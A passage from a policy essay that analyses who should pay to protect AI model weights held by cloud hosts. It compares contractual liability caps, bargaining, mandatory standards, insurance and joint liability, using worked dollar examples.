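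The calculation assumes that the host pays after any theft. If it pays only when its own protection has failed, it saves $300,000, which does not change the decision. The cap would have to rise to about $174 million before the host would pay for the measure out of self-interest.

The developer could offer to pay for the measure instead. Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that when transaction costs are low enough, people can agree on the efficient precaution whoever the law initially holds responsible for the loss. Here the developer bears $990 million of the loss and would save about $28.5 million, so it should be willing to pay the host $5 million. A developer that rents an entire building can bargain for security this way, and the price of a high-security data centre probably includes some such payments.

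Such a bargain could fail for several reasons. The developer may be unable to check that the host installed the monitoring or kept watching the alarms. In a shared building, each developer may wait for another to pay. Most seriously, the people a stolen model could hurt are not part of the negotiation. If only $150 million of the $1 billion loss fell on the two companies and the rest fell on the public, the companies would together save $4.3 million, so they would rationally refuse to spend $5 million, whatever their contract said about liability.

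A host might also invest to protect its reputation. If it expected a theft to cost it $200 million in lost business as well as the $10 million, the measure would save it about $6 million and be worth buying. This is a good reason to doubt that caps make large cloud companies indifferent to security. But customers can punish a host only for thefts they hear about and can trace to it.

### What cloud contracts usually say

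The standard agreements of AWS and Google Cloud have long tied the limit on the provider's liability to the fees a customer paid in the previous 12 months, and have excluded losses such as lost profits. AWS counts only the fees for the service that gave rise to the claim. If a thief stole a model checkpoint from its storage service, the limit might depend on the developer's storage bill and exclude the far larger amount the developer spends on GPUs.

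A liability limit based on fees has little connection to the value of what a thief could take. A developer that pays $10 million a year might have a model worth $1 billion, as in the example. A developer that pays the same host $2 billion a year could have a limit higher than its whole loss, provided the contract covers that kind of loss. The host therefore has a good financial reason to protect its largest customer and much less reason to protect a small developer with an unusually dangerous model.

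In *Negotiating Cloud Contracts* (2012), W. Kuan Hon, Christopher Millard and Ian Walden reported from interviews that limits on liability were among the terms customers most often negotiated. Providers generally resisted, though some large customers won concessions. The study is old and leading AI developers' contracts are mostly secret, so a developer with enough bargaining power may now have much better terms than providers' standard ones, but a smaller developer should assume that it does not.

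### Raising the cap

The most direct remedy is a higher liability cap for the theft of weights. Negotiated technology contracts sometimes include a separate, larger cap for data breaches. In the example, any cap between about $174 million and $826 million would lead both parties to take a $5 million precaution. Below that range the host would bear too little of the loss to take the precaution, and above it the developer would.

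A host that accepts a higher liability cap would want to charge for the extra risk. If it charged every customer the same, a company storing holiday photographs would help pay to protect AI models, so the higher cap should apply only to customers who declare that they hold valuable weights. A small host might accept a cap it could never pay. A GPU company with $50 million in assets has much the same incentive to protect weights under a $500 million cap as under a $50 million one, because bankruptcy limits its loss in either case.

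Even a large host could dispute the claim. The developer would then have to show that its weights were stolen, that the host was at fault and that the loss was as large as it claimed. The parties could avoid some of this dispute by agreeing on fixed payments for specific failures, such as $5 million for a missing entry log or an uninspected machine. The developer could collect these without waiting to learn whether anyone had copied the weights.

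### Setting mandatory standards

A government can require the precaution whatever the contract says. Regulation is the best answer when most of the harm would fall on the public, because a regulator can consider losses that the host and developer would ignore. It also avoids having to prove who caused a theft, since an inspector can penalise a host for a broken lock before anything is stolen.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, argues that federal agencies should be able to turn the industry's best practices into binding standards. It praised New York's original RAISE Act for requiring reasonable cybersecurity protections. The amended version instead requires large developers to publish their practices and follow them. This gives the state more information but, as in California, lets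 each developer choose its own level of protection.

Standards can become outdated or encourage companies to do only what an inspector will check. RAND found examples of both in other industries. A rule written around today's chips could also force a host to spend money on protections that a new attack has defeated. California requires annual recommendations on whether to update its definitions of frontier models and developers, but this review does not cover whether to add hosts.

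NIS2's rules are less likely to become outdated because they require measures appropriate to the danger and the state of the art. But a host cannot be sure in advance what a regulator will consider appropriate for a building that holds model weights. A sensible compromise would set a few basic duties for hosts, such as logging entry and reporting suspected thefts to customers, and leave the choice of technology open. The rules would have to name hosts explicitly, because otherwise a state could keep adding requirements for developers without regulating the company that controls access to the building.

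NIS2's fines also offset a low contractual cap on liability. In the example, the host would buy the $5 million measure if it expected a fine of at least $164 million after a theft, on top of the $10 million it would owe the developer. The law allows a fine of that size against a large company, but regulators can impose one only if the host broke the rules, and the host may reasonably expect a smaller fine or none.

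### Insuring the loss

An insurer could charge careful companies less and employ specialists to inspect them, which would help developers that cannot judge a host's security themselves. Insurance could also make sure that a small host can pay a large claim.

But the host's insurance premium reflects only what the host might have to pay. If the host's liability is capped at $10 million, the $5 million measure reduces the insurer's expected payments by $288,000, and the insurer has no reason to lower the premium by more than that. The cap has to rise before the host's insurance can encourage the right precautions. The developer's insurer would have more at stake but, like the developer, it would have difficulty checking the host's building.

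Insurers also have little to base their prices on, because there is no public record of confirmed weight thefts. One flaw in a widely used chip could lead to claims from many developers at once. Cyber policies often exclude the lost value of stolen intellectual property, and since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its stand-alone cyber policies to exclude some losses from state-backed attacks. A developer worried mainly about theft by a foreign intelligence service might find that its policy does not cover it. For now, insurance is more promising as a way to pay for investigations and victims' claims than to cover the loss of a $1 billion model.

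### Making both parties liable

Under joint liability, a victim can recover the full loss from either the host or the developer, and the two then settle their shares between themselves. This would help outsiders most, because they would not have to prove which company let the thief in. A hospital attacked with a stolen model, for example, would have no access to either company's logs and little chance of proving it. Each company would also have a reason to check the other's security, because it might have to pay for the other's mistakes.

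American AI law does not take this approach. New York's Act lets the developer blame others and gives the hospital no new right to sue. The hospital could still sue for negligence, but it would have to show that a company owed it a duty and that the criminal's act did not relieve the company of liability.

Joint liability could be unfair to a careful host with a careless developer as its customer. If the developer went bankrupt, the host might have to pay the whole claim for a loss caused by a password the developer never changed. Hosts could respond by refusing small developers, which would concentrate the industry further, or by demanding access to developers' systems to check them. That access would weaken the protections developers use to keep hosts away from their weights.

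The law could limit this unfairness by excusing a party from liability for the other's failure if that party had met its own standard and made the agreed checks. American airports already have a similar defence when a tenant in an approved security program breaks the rules. Under this rule, the hospital might recover nothing if both companies had met their standards. A compensation fund paid for by hosts and developers could cover such cases, although a flat contribution would not reward the more careful companies.
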